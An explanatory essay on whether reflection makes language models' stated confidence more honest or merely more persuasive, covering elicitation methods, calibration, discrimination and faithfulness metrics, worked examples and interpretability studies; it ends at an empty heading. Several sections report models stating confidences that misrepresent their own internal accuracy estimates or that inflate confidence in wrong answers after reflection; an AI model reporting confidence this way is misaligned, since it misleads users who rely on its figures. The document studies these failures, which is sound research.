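# Does reflecting on its own answer make a language model's confidence more honest, or only more persuasive?

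## How a model states its confidence and how it is made to reflect

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its wrong answers tend to read as smoothly as its right ones, so people who rely on it often want an estimate of how likely each answer is to be correct. A model's stated confidence is its own estimate of this, given as a probability or as a phrase that stands for one. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) describe the hope that confident answers can be shown directly and limited checking time kept for the doubtful ones.

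Reflection is any step in which a model re-examines an answer it has already reached. Suppose a user asks who the third president of the United States was, and the model answers James Monroe with 70% confidence. The correct answer is Thomas Jefferson. The user tells the model to read its answer over. The model writes a few sentences about Monroe's place among the founders, finds no mistake and raises its confidence to 90%. The higher figure looks better supported because the model has checked its answer, but the answer is still wrong. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar shift when Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reviewed its own reasoning. The share of its confidences between 90% and 95% nearly doubled, and its confidences matched its accuracy less well.

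One case like Monroe's is little evidence either way, since the same review might lower the model's confidence in a dozen other mistakes. It takes many questions to tell whether reflection makes the model's confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones, or only makes it sound better justified.

### Getting a confidence out of a model

The simplest way to get a model's confidence is to ask for it. In their most basic prompt, Mei and colleagues asked for an answer and a confidence between 0 and 100. Other researchers use phrases instead of numbers. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) gave models a choice of ten, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering a tenth of the range. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) used seven, from "very low" to "very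 high", and chose to space them evenly between 0 and 1, so "somewhat high" counts as 0.67.

Asking a model for its confidence requires only the ordinary text interface, so it works on closed commercial models. But the score a model gives depends partly on how the question is worded. Meyer and colleagues held 99 trivia answers fixed for each of two models and asked for the confidence again in equivalent words. The scores changed by 0.04 to 0.08 on average, and the rewording alone moved between 4% and 9% of answers across a threshold of 0.8.

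A researcher can also skip the asking and look at the probabilities with which the model writes. Before each token, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token it might write next. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p(w) = exp(y_w / T) / Σ_k exp(y_k / T)

Here y_w is the score of token w, the sum runs over all the candidate tokens, and T is the temperature, a setting that makes the choice more random as it rises. On a multiple-choice question, the researcher stops the model just before the answer letter and reads the probabilities of A, B, C and D. Free-form answers are harder because the same answer can be worded in different ways, which split the probability between them. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". The method also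 needs the logits, which open-weight models provide because anyone can download their parameters. The closed reasoning models that Mei and colleagues studied generally did not provide them.

Kadavath and colleagues introduced a method called P(True) to get around the paraphrase problem. The model first writes an answer. The researcher then shows it the question and that answer, asks whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False, and reads the probability the model assigns to "(A)". Judging a single answer this way differs from multiple choice, where the model only has to compare the options. When the same researchers replaced the last option of multiple-choice questions with "none of the above", accuracy fell and the probabilities became less reliable, which suggests that picking the best option is easier than telling whether any option is good enough.

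The original form of P(True) requires access to the model's logits. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) used this form, asking in a fresh chat and averaging over both orders of the two options. It still treated the result as a raw score to recalibrate on questions with known answers. Meyer and colleagues instead had the model report P(True) as a number in a second call, which works without logits but is another stated confidence. Results labelled P(True) can therefore measure different things in different papers.

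The remaining method measures how often the model repeats its answer instead of using the confidence it reports. The researcher asks the same question several more times, with some randomness in the sampling, and calculates the share of new answers that match the original. If the original answer is Monroe and one in five new answers is also Monroe, agreement is 20%. This needs only text access but takes several extra calls to the model. *Read Your Own Mind* (2025) used ten samples and a refinement called semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning before measuring how widely they vary. Agreement can be high even when the answer is wrong, because a model can make the same mistake every time. When Meyer and colleagues drew three extra samples per question, all three matched the original answer in four of DeepSeek Flash's nine errors and two of Claude Sonnet 5's eight.

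The methods do not all measure the same quantity. In that experiment, DeepSeek's P(True) averaged 0.78 although 91% of its answers were right. The confidence it had stated along with the answers was much closer to its accuracy. A study that measures confidence one way before reflection and another way afterwards can therefore find a change that reflection did not cause.

### Four forms of reflection

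Some reflection happens before the user sees any answer. A chain of thought is the working a model writes out before its final answer. A reasoning model is trained to write a long chain first, usually by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct results. Within the chain, the model may reach a result, write "Wait", and go back. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, show an example from Llama 3.3 70B, which is not a reasoning model. They changed the overtime rate in its half-written solution to a wage problem from 1.2 to 1.5 times normal pay. When the model continued, it noted that the problem gives 1.2 and redid the calculation. A model that re-checks its work this way normally states its confidence only at the end, so there is no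 earlier confidence to compare it with. *Read Your Own Mind* obtained earlier ones by stopping the chain at a set length, or allowing no chain at all, and asking the model for its confidence at that point.

In self-verification, the model judges whether its finished answer is correct, without being told to look for faults. Examples include P(True) and the prompt that *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023) calls self-probing: "How likely is the above answer to be correct?" Measuring confidence this way is itself an act of reflection, because the model has to reread its answer to judge it.

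Self-critique tells the model to find faults in its answer, either in a later turn or in the same reply. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) uses a single prompt that requires the model to reason, answer, and assess "the shakiest step" and whether another answer is defensible, before it gives a number for its confidence. The critique prompt in *CritiCal* (2025) tells the model to give a lower percentage if it is unsure, which could lower its stated confidence whether or not the critique found any faults.

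In the fourth form, the model may change only its stated confidence after reflecting, a change called a confidence revision. Mei and colleagues isolated it by passing the first reasoning trace to a second instance of the model and asking how likely the original answer was to be correct. They did not let the model change the answer, both to keep attention on the reasoning and because models that are unsure of a fact tend to waver between alternatives when asked again. They tried three prompts: the mildest asked for a neutral review, a stricter one told the model to find flaws, and the strictest did the same but hid the earlier confidence. The forms can therefore overlap, because a model can criticise an answer it isn't allowed to replace.

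### Who reflects, and whether the answer may change

Researchers can have a model reflect on its answer in the same conversation or have a fresh copy do it. This choice can alter an experiment's result as much as the form of reflection does. In the same conversation, the model's input contains everything written so far, including its reasoning and first answer, which are marked as its own. A fresh copy has the same parameters but starts with an empty conversation, so its input contains only what the researcher pastes in.

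Labeling an answer as a model's own is enough to raise the model's confidence in it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed six open-weight models identical answers, once as the model's own words and once as the user's. The models' confidence was on average 16 to 27 points higher when the answers were presented as their own, depending on the elicitation method.

The benefit of using a fresh copy to find mistakes is less clear. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation script and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them. Reviewers in a fresh session, given only the finished text, found 27% of the errors, and about 32% of their complaints were genuine. A second review in the original session found 23% of the errors, with 21% of complaints genuine. A single review in the original session did about as well as the fresh one, finding 28%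 of the errors, with 26% of complaints genuine. The study is small, Song had to discard one run because its records were unreliable, and the fresh and repeated reviews also differed in language. The study supports the view that a fresh review is more useful than a second review in the same session, but not that it is better than a single review in the original session.

The other choice is whether the model may change its answer when it reflects. If it may, its confidence before and after reflection can refer to different answers. For example, a model that first answers Monroe with 70% confidence and then Jefferson with 90% has not become more confident in its original answer. Whether a rise in average confidence is justified also depends on whether the answers have improved.

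Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, sets out the arithmetic of free revision. Let *a* be the share of first answers that are right, *c* the share of wrong answers the model corrects when challenged, and *k* the share of right answers it abandons. Accuracy then changes by

Δ = (1 − a)c − ak

which is a gain only when a is below c/(c + k). An older result shows what the rule implies. *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) told GPT-4-turbo to think again on a task about formal fallacies. The model corrected 98% of its wrong first answers, which sounds superb, and abandoned 83% of its right ones. At those rates, reconsidering helps only a model that was right less than 54% of the time to begin with. A model that switches so readily in both cases is hardly sorting its answers at all.

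These rates can change for the same model depending on how long its replies are allowed to be. The small open model Qwen3-4B corrected 12% of its wrong answers when Lee capped its replies at 96 tokens, and 43% when the cap was 1,024.

Holding the answer fixed makes the comparison cleaner, because the model's confidence before and after reflection applies to the same claim. It is also somewhat artificial, because a model that works out the right answer while reflecting can show this only by lowering its confidence in the wrong one.

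### History: from 2022 to reasoning training

Two papers from before the reasoning models shaped this debate. In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues, at Anthropic, had models of up to 52 billion parameters answer trivia, arithmetic, mathematical word problems and programming tasks. They then measured P(True), the probability a model assigns to its answer being correct. In the largest model, answers that scored above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers in general, and the ability to judge answers mostly grew with model size. But without worked examples in the prompt, scores clustered near 50%, and models of every size were better at telling right from wrong in a smaller model's answers than in their own. Models judged their answers to short-answer tasks significantly better when the researchers showed them five of their own attempts at a question before asking about one of them.

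A year later Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested whether models could act on such judgements. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer for problems, and answered again using the review. They measured accuracy rather than confidence. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. On the multiple-choice set CommonSenseQA, GPT-3.5's fell from 75.8% to 38.1% in one round. Earlier papers had reported gains, but Huang and colleagues traced some of these to experimenters using the known correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. When the correct answers were used this way, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on GSM8K, but the gain disappeared without them.

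The two findings conflict less than their titles suggest. GPT-4 started at 95.5% accuracy. By Lee's rule, even if it had corrected half of its wrong answers, its accuracy would have fallen if it had also replaced more than about 2.4% of its right answers with wrong ones. A rough sense of which answers are doubtful may therefore be good enough for a confidence score but far too imprecise for deciding which answers to change.

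Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, replied that the review prompt was biased. In one example, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that a snake in tall grass would be in a field. It switched to a tropical forest when told to "find problems" with its answer, but kept the answer when asked neutrally to verify it. With neutral wording and the temperature at zero, GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA rose from 75.9% to between 76.0% and 76.5% when it had reasoned before answering. This gain of at most 0.6 points suggests that the neutral prompt mainly prevented the damage caused by the biased one.

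Later models and reasoning training reopened the question. Silver and colleagues planted errors in models' half-written solutions and let them continue without telling them to check their work. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 still solved 89% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 96% without the planted errors, while Gemma 2 27B, a smaller model without reasoning training, fell from 91% to 12%. Planted errors may be easier to spot than a model's natural mistakes, so the 89% probably overstates R1's ability to correct its own. Early evidence on confidence was mixed. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) reported that the stated confidence of reasoning models tracked their accuracy more closely than that of comparable models without reasoning training, whereas *Multiple Choice Questions* (2025) found that reasoning before answering made models surer of the option they chose,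 especially when it was wrong.

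## What makes a revised confidence more honest or only more persuasive

Those two findings can both be true, because a model can grow more confident while its confidence becomes either a better or a worse guide to whether its answers are correct. Whether reflection makes confidence more honest depends on what "honest" means, and researchers use it in at least three senses: calibration, discrimination and faithfulness.

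### Calibration, discrimination and faithfulness

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy over many answers. If a model gives 200 answers a confidence of 70% each, about 140 of them should be right. Mei and colleagues write perfect calibration as

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p

Here Ŷ is the model's answer, Y is the correct answer and P̂ is the stated confidence, so the definition requires that a share p of the answers given with confidence p be correct. It applies to groups of answers, so a model can satisfy it without indicating which 60 of the 200 answers are wrong.

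Discrimination is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) describes a person who gets 60% of a general-knowledge test right, and who gives 90% confidence to every right answer and 80% to every wrong one. Her calibration is poor, because none of her answers at 80% are right, but her confidence still separates all her right answers from her wrong ones.

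Faithfulness is agreement between the confidence a model states and its own internal estimate, which researchers often infer from the model's behavior. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, count a model as internally confident in an answer if it would probably give the same answer when asked again. By that standard, a model that names Monroe as the third president in 19 of 20 attempts and states 95% confidence is perfectly faithful, although the answer is wrong. Yona and colleagues consider faithfulness the more achievable goal because a model only has to detect its own state, not whether that state matches the world.

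Faithfulness, calibration and discrimination can conflict. Suppose a model repeats its answers 90% of the time on questions where it is right 67% of the time. A faithful confidence would be 90% and a calibrated one 67%. Training can also improve discrimination while worsening calibration. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, found that instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, had this effect on two internal signals, token probabilities and agreement between samples.

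Reflection may have a similar effect on faithfulness. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, split each response into claims. They compared how decisive each claim sounded, as another model judged it, with the share of 20 further responses that supported it:

F = 1 − (1/N) Σ_n |dec(A_n) − conf(A_n)|

Here A_n is one of the N claims, dec is its decisiveness and conf is the model's internal confidence in it, both between 0 and 1. The next test used Fact-and-Reflection, a calibration prompt that has a model set out relevant facts and reflect on them before it gives a confidence. Faithfulness in four models fell from a range of 0.51 to 0.62 to a range of 0.17 to 0.29. The size of the drop is hard to trust. For single-claim answers with evenly spread internal confidences, average F cannot go below 0.25, so the confidences in this test were probably bunched together. Still, the experiment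 doesn't support the idea that a reflection prompt built for calibration also makes a model more faithful.

### When a revision is only more persuasive

People who read a model's answer judge how likely it is to be right, and researchers can score that judgment in the same way as the model's own confidence. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared the calibration and discrimination of readers with those of the models whose answers they read.

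Reflection is merely more persuasive when it raises a reader's belief in the answers without helping the reader tell right ones from wrong ones. Suppose a reader gives right answers a 70% chance of being correct and wrong answers 60%. After reading the model's review of each answer, the reader gives them 85% and 75%. The gap is still 10 points, so the reader trusts all the answers more but is no better at spotting mistakes. This can happen even if every sentence of the review is true and nothing in it is meant to mislead. Length alone may be enough, since Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations raised readers' confidence even when the answers were no more accurate.

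The definition doesn't require the reader to end up trusting the model too much. A reader who distrusted an accurate model might become better calibrated after reading its reviews, but telling the reader how often the model is right could have had the same effect.

### ECE, the Brier score and AUROC

Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the usual measure of calibration. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and average the gaps, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of the answers:

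ECE = Σ_m (n_m / N) · |acc_m − conf_m|

A lower expected calibration error (ECE) is better, but the score depends partly on how researchers group answers into confidence bins. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) scored a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. Its ECE on the same answers was 0.050 with 15 bins and 0.034 with 10.

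The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence p_i and the outcome y_i, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) Σ_i (p_i − y_i)²

A wrong answer costs 0.81 at a confidence of 0.9 but only 0.09 at 0.3, so confident mistakes weigh heavily. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, explain, a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the true probabilities. The score mixes calibration with discrimination, but a standard decomposition separates them:

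Brier = Σ_k (n_k / N)(p_k − a_k)² − Σ_k (n_k / N)(a_k − a)² + a(1 − a)

Here k indexes the confidence levels the model uses, a_k is the accuracy at level k, and a is the overall accuracy. The first sum measures calibration error. The sum after the minus sign, called resolution, grows as accuracy differs more between confidence levels. The last term depends only on overall accuracy.

AUROC measures discrimination alone. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

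AUROC = Pr(s⁺ > s⁻) + ½ Pr(s⁺ = s⁻)

Here s⁺ is the confidence in a right answer and s⁻ the confidence in a wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 means confidence doesn't help rank right answers above wrong ones, and 1 means every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one. Because only the order matters, adding the same amount to every confidence leaves AUROC unchanged.

Yona and colleagues report that published AUROCs for factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85, and they use a simulation to show how modest this is. Their simulated model was well calibrated, had an AUROC of 0.71 and got 25% of its answers wrong. To cut its error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, a user would also have to discard 52% of the correct ones.

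### Three revisions of the same 100 answers

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. It states a confidence of 0.9 for 60 answers, of which 40 are right, and 0.7 for the other 40, of which 20 are right. Accuracy is therefore 0.667 at the higher level and 0.5 at the lower one, and

ECE = 0.6 × |0.667 − 0.9| + 0.4 × |0.5 − 0.7| = 0.22

There are 60 × 40 = 2,400 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. The right answer has the higher confidence in 800 of the pairs and the two tie in 1,200, so

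AUROC = (800 + 600) / 2,400 = 0.583

The model is overconfident, and its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones only a little better than chance. It reflects and revises its confidence without changing any answers. The table compares three possible outcomes.

| Revision | Mean confidence, right answers | Mean confidence, wrong answers | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.833 | 0.800 | 0.220 | 0.282 | 0.583 |
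| A: every confidence drops by 0.22 | 0.613 | 0.580 | 0.016 | 0.234 | 0.583 |
| B: 15 of the wrong answers at 0.9 drop to 0.3 | 0.833 | 0.575 | 0.130 | 0.174 | 0.833 |
| C: every confidence goes to 0.95 | 0.950 | 0.950 | 0.350 | 0.363 | 0.500 |

Revision A lowers the model's confidence by 0.22 on every answer, right or wrong. Its ECE is by far the lowest, because 0.22 happens to be the difference between the model's average confidence and its accuracy. But the revision adds no information about any particular answer. Someone who knew the model's past accuracy could have replaced 0.9 with 0.67 and 0.7 with 0.5 without asking it to reflect, and would have got a Brier score of 0.233, slightly better than A's.

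Revision B is a differential shift, which lowers confidence more on wrong answers than on right ones. The wrong answers end up with almost the same average confidence as in A, but the right ones keep their original confidence, and resolution rises from 0.007 to 0.096. No fixed correction could have done this, because those 15 wrong answers started with the same confidence as 40 right ones, and any rule that used only the number 0.9 would have treated all 55 alike. To separate them, the model must have used information that its first confidence didn't express.

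A user who accepts every answer with a confidence of at least 0.9 would accept 60 answers before reflection, a third of them wrong. After B, the user accepts 45, and 11% are wrong. After C, the user accepts all 100, and 40% are wrong, so C is only more persuasive for anyone who takes the figures at face value. After A, the user accepts none, but lowering the threshold to 0.68 gives the same 60 answers as before reflection, with the same 20 mistakes.

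A researcher who reported only ECE would rank A above B. Mei and colleagues used ECE and the largest gap in any one bin to test whether models became better calibrated when they reviewed their own reasoning. OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek's R1 did, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not. Neither measure shows whether the models became less confident specifically in their wrong answers or in all their answers.

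Real checks can behave much like A. In *Multi-Agent Reasoning with Consistency Verification Improves Uncertainty Calibration in Medical MCQA* (2026), a verification step moved all of a model's confidences towards its actual accuracy. ECE improved, while AUROC stayed the same or fell slightly. The step rewarded consistent reasoning, which can still lead to a wrong answer. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) looked for both kinds of shift in coding agents and found that the result depended on the model.

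AUROC can also mislead when the model is allowed to change its answers. Suppose the model corrects all 20 of the mistakes it made at 0.7 confidence and leaves every confidence unchanged. Its accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, but its AUROC falls from 0.583 to 0.25, because the only mistakes left are ones to which it gave high confidence. Fleming and Lau warn about a related problem in studies of people, whose confidence tends to separate right answers from wrong ones better on easier tasks. A change in AUROC after the model revises its answers is therefore weak evidence about self-knowledge unless the researchers also report which answers changed.

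### Recalibration

Replacing 0.9 with 0.67 and 0.7 with 0.5 is an example of recalibration, which uses a fixed rule to make each confidence more accurate. Researchers find the rule by checking how often the model's answers are right at each confidence level. A common version, temperature scaling, adjusts the temperature in the formula for token probabilities. In *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025), the best temperatures were mostly between 5 and 10. These temperatures lowered confidence on every question and reduced expected calibration error (ECE), but the scores still separated right answers from wrong ones poorly.

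The rule works only for questions like those used to derive it. If a model is right 95% of the time on easy arithmetic and states 95% confidence in each answer, subtracting 0.22 because that suited a set of trivia questions would raise its ECE from zero to 0.22. Someone using a model for an unfamiliar kind of legal question may have no marked answers to derive a new rule from, and a handful may not be enough. The same study used only correctness labels to train models to state their confidence. With few labels, the models seemed to learn roughly how accurate they were overall, but not which answers were more likely to be wrong.

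A uniform shift can therefore be useful where there are no labels. If models are usually overconfident on hard questions, a prompt that slightly lowers their confidence in every answer will usually bring it closer to their actual accuracy. But without labels, nobody can check whether the confidence was too high, or by how much. Lowering it would have made the P(True) scores that Meyer and colleagues got from DeepSeek Flash less accurate, because they were already too low.

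### Hard cases

If the model in the example gave every answer a confidence of 0.6, its average accuracy, its ECE would be zero and its AUROC would be 0.5, which is no better than chance. Its Brier score would be 0.24, better than the 0.282 it got when its confidences carried at least a little information. So neither ECE nor a Brier score that hasn't been split into its components is enough to show that a confidence is useful.

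Ghosh and colleagues tested small Qwen2.5 models on 842 questions, and the models got 28% right. After recalibration, the models' stated confidence stayed near 28% and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.033, compared with 0.068 for agreement between repeated samples. But agreement had twice the resolution and a better Brier score (0.147 compared with 0.171), so a user choosing between them by ECE would have picked the signal that was worse at finding mistakes.

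Faithfulness scores have a similar weakness, because a model can score well without ever varying its expressed confidence. Liu and colleagues averaged their scores so that every level of internal confidence counted equally. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) gives 0.5 as the baseline score for a model whose expressed confidence is random or never changes. That is correct for a model that always sounds certain, but one that always expressed 50% would be off by only 0.25 on average. It would score 0.75, well above the 0.50 to 0.62 that the sixteen models in *MetaFaith* averaged with their best prompts.

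Yona and colleagues call a wrong answer an "honest mistake" if the model is internally confident in it and says so. They think only more knowledge can fix such errors. Reflection can also produce them. Suppose a model gives the wrong answer "Monroe" in 14 of 20 attempts and states 70% confidence. Rereading its answer makes it more committed, so that it would now say "Monroe" in 18 of 20 attempts, and it states 90%. The model is faithful both times, but it has become surer of something false. If this happens more with wrong answers than with right ones, discrimination gets worse while faithfulness stays perfect. Faithfulness therefore shows that a model isn't hiding its doubts, but it can't show that reflection helped.

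A model's confidence can be accurate for the wrong reason. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* describes models without reasoning training that worked out an answer to a multiple-choice question and then looked for it among the options. They tended to state 95% confidence if it was there and 85% if they had to settle for the nearest option, which gave some of them a higher AUROC than their reasoning counterparts. This cue is real evidence, since an answer missing from the options must be wrong, but it comes from the list of options, so the advantage would vanish on an open-ended question.

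The wording of a question can be a cue too. Ghosh and colleagues trained their probes to predict, before a model answered, whether its sampled answers would disagree. In nine of eleven tests on factual questions, a classifier that saw only the words of the question did as well as the probe at the earliest layer where the probe worked. A model that seems to detect its own uncertainty may therefore be recognizing a kind of question that tends to produce inconsistent answers.

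How the revised confidence separates right answers from wrong ones hardly matters to a user whose questions resemble the test questions, because it helps them find mistakes either way. It matters more for claims about reflection. A model that lowered its confidence whenever a question mentioned an obscure person would probably produce a differential shift between right and wrong answers without rereading its own. Researchers can check for this by testing whether a predictor given only the question matches the revised confidence. If it does, the improvement is no evidence that the model examined its answer.

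## What a stated confidence draws on inside the model

Re-examining an answer is useful only if the model's first stated confidence failed to express an estimate it already had of whether the answer is right, or if the model can work out something new. Researchers can look for such an estimate in open-weight models, where they can read and change the numbers the model computes to produce each word.

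### First-order and second-order confidence

In *first-order* confidence, one signal both picks the answer and sets the confidence in it. In *second-order* confidence, a partly separate evaluation sets the confidence. Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, work out the difference for a person who must say whether something on a screen is moving left or right. Noisy evidence X_act reaches the person, who answers "right" if it is above zero and "left" otherwise. Confidence is the probability that the choice a matches the true direction d:

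z = P(a = d | X_conf, a)

X_conf is the evidence that the confidence is based on, which in the first-order case is X_act. Suppose the true direction is −1 or +1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. A reading of +0.05 makes the person answer "right" with 52.5% confidence, and a reading of −0.05 would have made her answer "left" with the same confidence. Her confidence can never fall below 50%, because any evidence that would push it lower would have changed her answer, so she can be unsure but can't conclude that she is wrong.

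She now also gets a second reading, with its own independent noise. The first reading is +0.05, so she answers "right", but the second is −1. The second reading alone puts the chance of rightward movement at 12%. Her choice is also evidence, because choices in this set-up are correct 84% of the time, and counting it raises her confidence to 42%. That is still below half, so she can tell that she has probably made a mistake. If the two readings had the same noise, they would always agree and she could not detect mistakes this way. Fleming and Daw describe a postdecisional case, in which further evidence arriving after the choice can also push confidence below half.

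For a language model, the first-order signal is the set of token probabilities. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, point out that a model at temperature zero always writes the most probable token. If "Monroe" has a probability of 40% and "Jefferson" 35%, the model could report 40% confidence in Monroe, but neither figure is a reason to prefer Jefferson. Kumaran and colleagues compare a second-order signal to recognition rather than recall. Someone who can't recall a name may still recognize that the one they came up with is wrong.

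### When the estimate forms

A model might work out its confidence only when a user asks for it, or it might form an estimate automatically and look it up later. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) investigated which of these happens. They mainly used Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google DeepMind, where they work.

Gemma processes text through 62 layers. At each layer, it represents each token as a long list of numbers called an activation. An activation can depend only on the text up to and including its token. The researchers showed Gemma a trivia question and its own earlier answer, followed by a line break and then a request to rate the answer with one of ten phrases, without any reasoning. The activation at the line break therefore can't depend on the request.

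Their first intervention was steering, which adds a chosen pattern to an activation to see whether the output changes. They took 25 questions that Gemma had rated "Almost certain" and 25 that it had rated "No chance", all answered correctly, and subtracted the average activation of one group from that of the other. Adding the difference at the line break raised Gemma's ratings on other questions, and subtracting it lowered them, with the strongest effect at layers 21 to 25. Steering also worked at the colon just before the rating, but only at later layers, 30 to 35. It had no effect at the token after the line break or at the token just before the answer, where Gemma computes the probabilities for the answer's first word. The lack of effect just before the answer is hard to reconcile with a purely first-order account.

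Patching damages the input and then restores one of the model's original activations. When the researchers replaced the words of the answer with a meaningless average, Gemma's confidence fell to the lowest class. Restoring the activation at the line break, at a single layer, recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring the one at the next token recovered none. Noising leaves the input intact and overwrites one activation with an average. Doing this at the line break only partly disrupted the ratings, so some of the information probably travels by other routes.

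These results don't show whether the activation at the line break carries confidence or just facts about the answer. To find out, the researchers swapped activations between questions. When they took a question on which Gemma had reported high confidence and replaced its line-break activation with one from a low-confidence question, Gemma's rating dropped, although the text of the question and answer hadn't changed. The opposite swap raised the rating. Swaps between questions with similar ratings had no such effect, so the activation must carry something about confidence that applies to any question.

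The researchers also blocked attention, the mechanism by which one token draws on earlier ones. With a short prompt, blocking attention from the final colon to the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than a control did. Blocking its attention to the line break changed about 21%. With the longer prompt, this second block made no difference, perhaps because the more than one hundred tokens of instructions in between could pass the information along. On the whole, the evidence favors the view that Gemma forms an estimate when it reads the answer and retrieves that estimate when asked.

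The estimate also contains more than token probabilities. Six summaries of the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, and the line-break activation explained a further 38%. Kumaran and colleagues interpret this as a richer, second-order evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. But in the same data, stated confidence was slightly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones than the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

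Qwen 2.5 7B, a smaller model from Alibaba, showed the same pattern with weaker steering effects. Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model from the French company Mistral, was a harder test because it writes out its reasoning before it answers. Patching and swapping at the line break still worked, but Magistral rated about 92% of its answers "Almost certain", which left mostly upward swaps to measure. Noising the line break had no effect because information about confidence had built up across the chain of thought, most strongly at its last token, and those other copies remained. A reasoning model may therefore form much of its confidence estimate before it writes its final answer.

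### An accurate signal that the rating leaves out

An estimate that exists early and drives the rating could still be inaccurate. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, compared it with information about accuracy in three open model families of 7 to 8 billion parameters. One prompt told the model to solve a problem and didn't mention confidence. They recorded the activation at the end of this prompt, before the model had written anything, and trained a probe to predict how often the model would get the problem right in 50 attempts. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output correlated at 0.80 with the actual success rate. A separate prompt asked the model only to rate its chance of solving the problem, and they trained a second probe to predict that rating.

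Each probe amounts to a direction in the space of activations, and the angle between two directions u and v is usually given by its cosine:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

A cosine of 1 means the directions coincide, and 0 means they are at right angles. Miao and Ungar found a cosine below 0.04 at every layer. They conclude that the model has good information about its accuracy but does not use it when stating a confidence.

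Readings along two directions at right angles can still rise and fall together if activations vary mostly along a diagonal between them. To check for this, Miao and Ungar found ten directions for stated confidence and ten for accuracy. Deleting all ten accuracy directions left the confidence probe with 96% to 99% of its predictive power. At most layers, the highest correlation between the two sets of readings was between 0.23 and 0.36. Stated confidence and accuracy are therefore weakly related in these models, which fits an AUROC somewhat above 0.5.

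When Miao and Ungar adjusted each stated confidence to match the accuracy probe, expected calibration error (ECE) on competition mathematics fell from 0.149–0.360 to 0.033–0.107. This shows that the model contains information about whether its answers are correct, which a researcher can extract by training a probe on answers marked right or wrong. A model rereading its answer has no such probe and may be unable to access the same information. Kumaran and colleagues could also read correctness from positions in Gemma where steering had no effect.

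The accuracy probe gives each problem one score before any answer exists, so it may only be recognizing hard problems, much as the question-only classifiers of Ghosh and colleagues did. If a model solves a problem in 30 of 50 attempts, the probe can't identify which 20 went wrong, which is what reflection on a finished answer needs to do.

Miao and Ungar also report that the directions for confidence and accuracy relate differently when one prompt asks for both a rating and a solution. The cosine between them was as high as +0.26 when the model only rated itself, and as low as −0.63 with the joint prompt. They call this "reasoning contamination". But the joint prompt asked for the rating first, and they recorded the activations before the model wrote any of its solution. The result suggests that being told to solve the problem alters the rating, but it provides little evidence about the effect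 of the reasoning itself.

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) found a similar gap in event forecasting. Probes recovered a well-calibrated confidence from inside the model, but the model's stated probabilities distorted it. The paper calls overconfidence "less a failure of self-knowledge than of self-report". The forecast was also largely settled before the model began its chain of thought.

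### Circuits that inflate confidence

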